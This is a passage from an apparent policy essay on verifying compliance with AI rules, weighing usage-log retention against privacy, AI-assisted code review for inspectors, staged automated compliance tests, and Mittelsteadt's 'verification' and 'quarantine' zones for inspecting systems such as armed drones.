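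Monitoring also exposes lawful users, because the usage logs that could reveal a banned system contain their medical questions and private messages. Baker and colleagues propose encrypting such data, keeping it in the owner's own country and deleting it after perhaps a few days if nothing looks wrong. But weak signals take time to accumulate. An employee may need months to decide to report a violation, and by then the logs that could confirm the report would be gone. Keeping the logs for years would preserve that evidence, but it would also mean storing the conversations of millions of people who are under no suspicion.

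Scher suggests that an AI system could instead review a company's code and research documents and report only possible violations to inspectors. That would protect staff and trade secrets, but Scher acknowledges that inspectors would have to make sure the system received all the relevant code and that nobody had tricked it.

Companies have good reason to fear for their trade secrets. In the Red Bull case, the Commission took five terabytes of data from the premises and asked for another 16.6. Baker and colleagues would instead start with automated tests that show inspectors only whether a company has complied, and release more information only if the result is unclear.

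Mittelsteadt proposes dividing a system into "verification zones", which inspectors may examine, and "quarantine zones", which stay secret. In an armed drone, inspectors would read the code that fires the weapon and trace where its commands come from. If a command could come from a quarantine zone, they would assume AI might have given it. This works when the forbidden function is separate from the secrets. Under Amodei's waiting period, the two would be in the same place, because the code for the next model is both the company's most valuable secret and the evidence of whether the new model helped write it.
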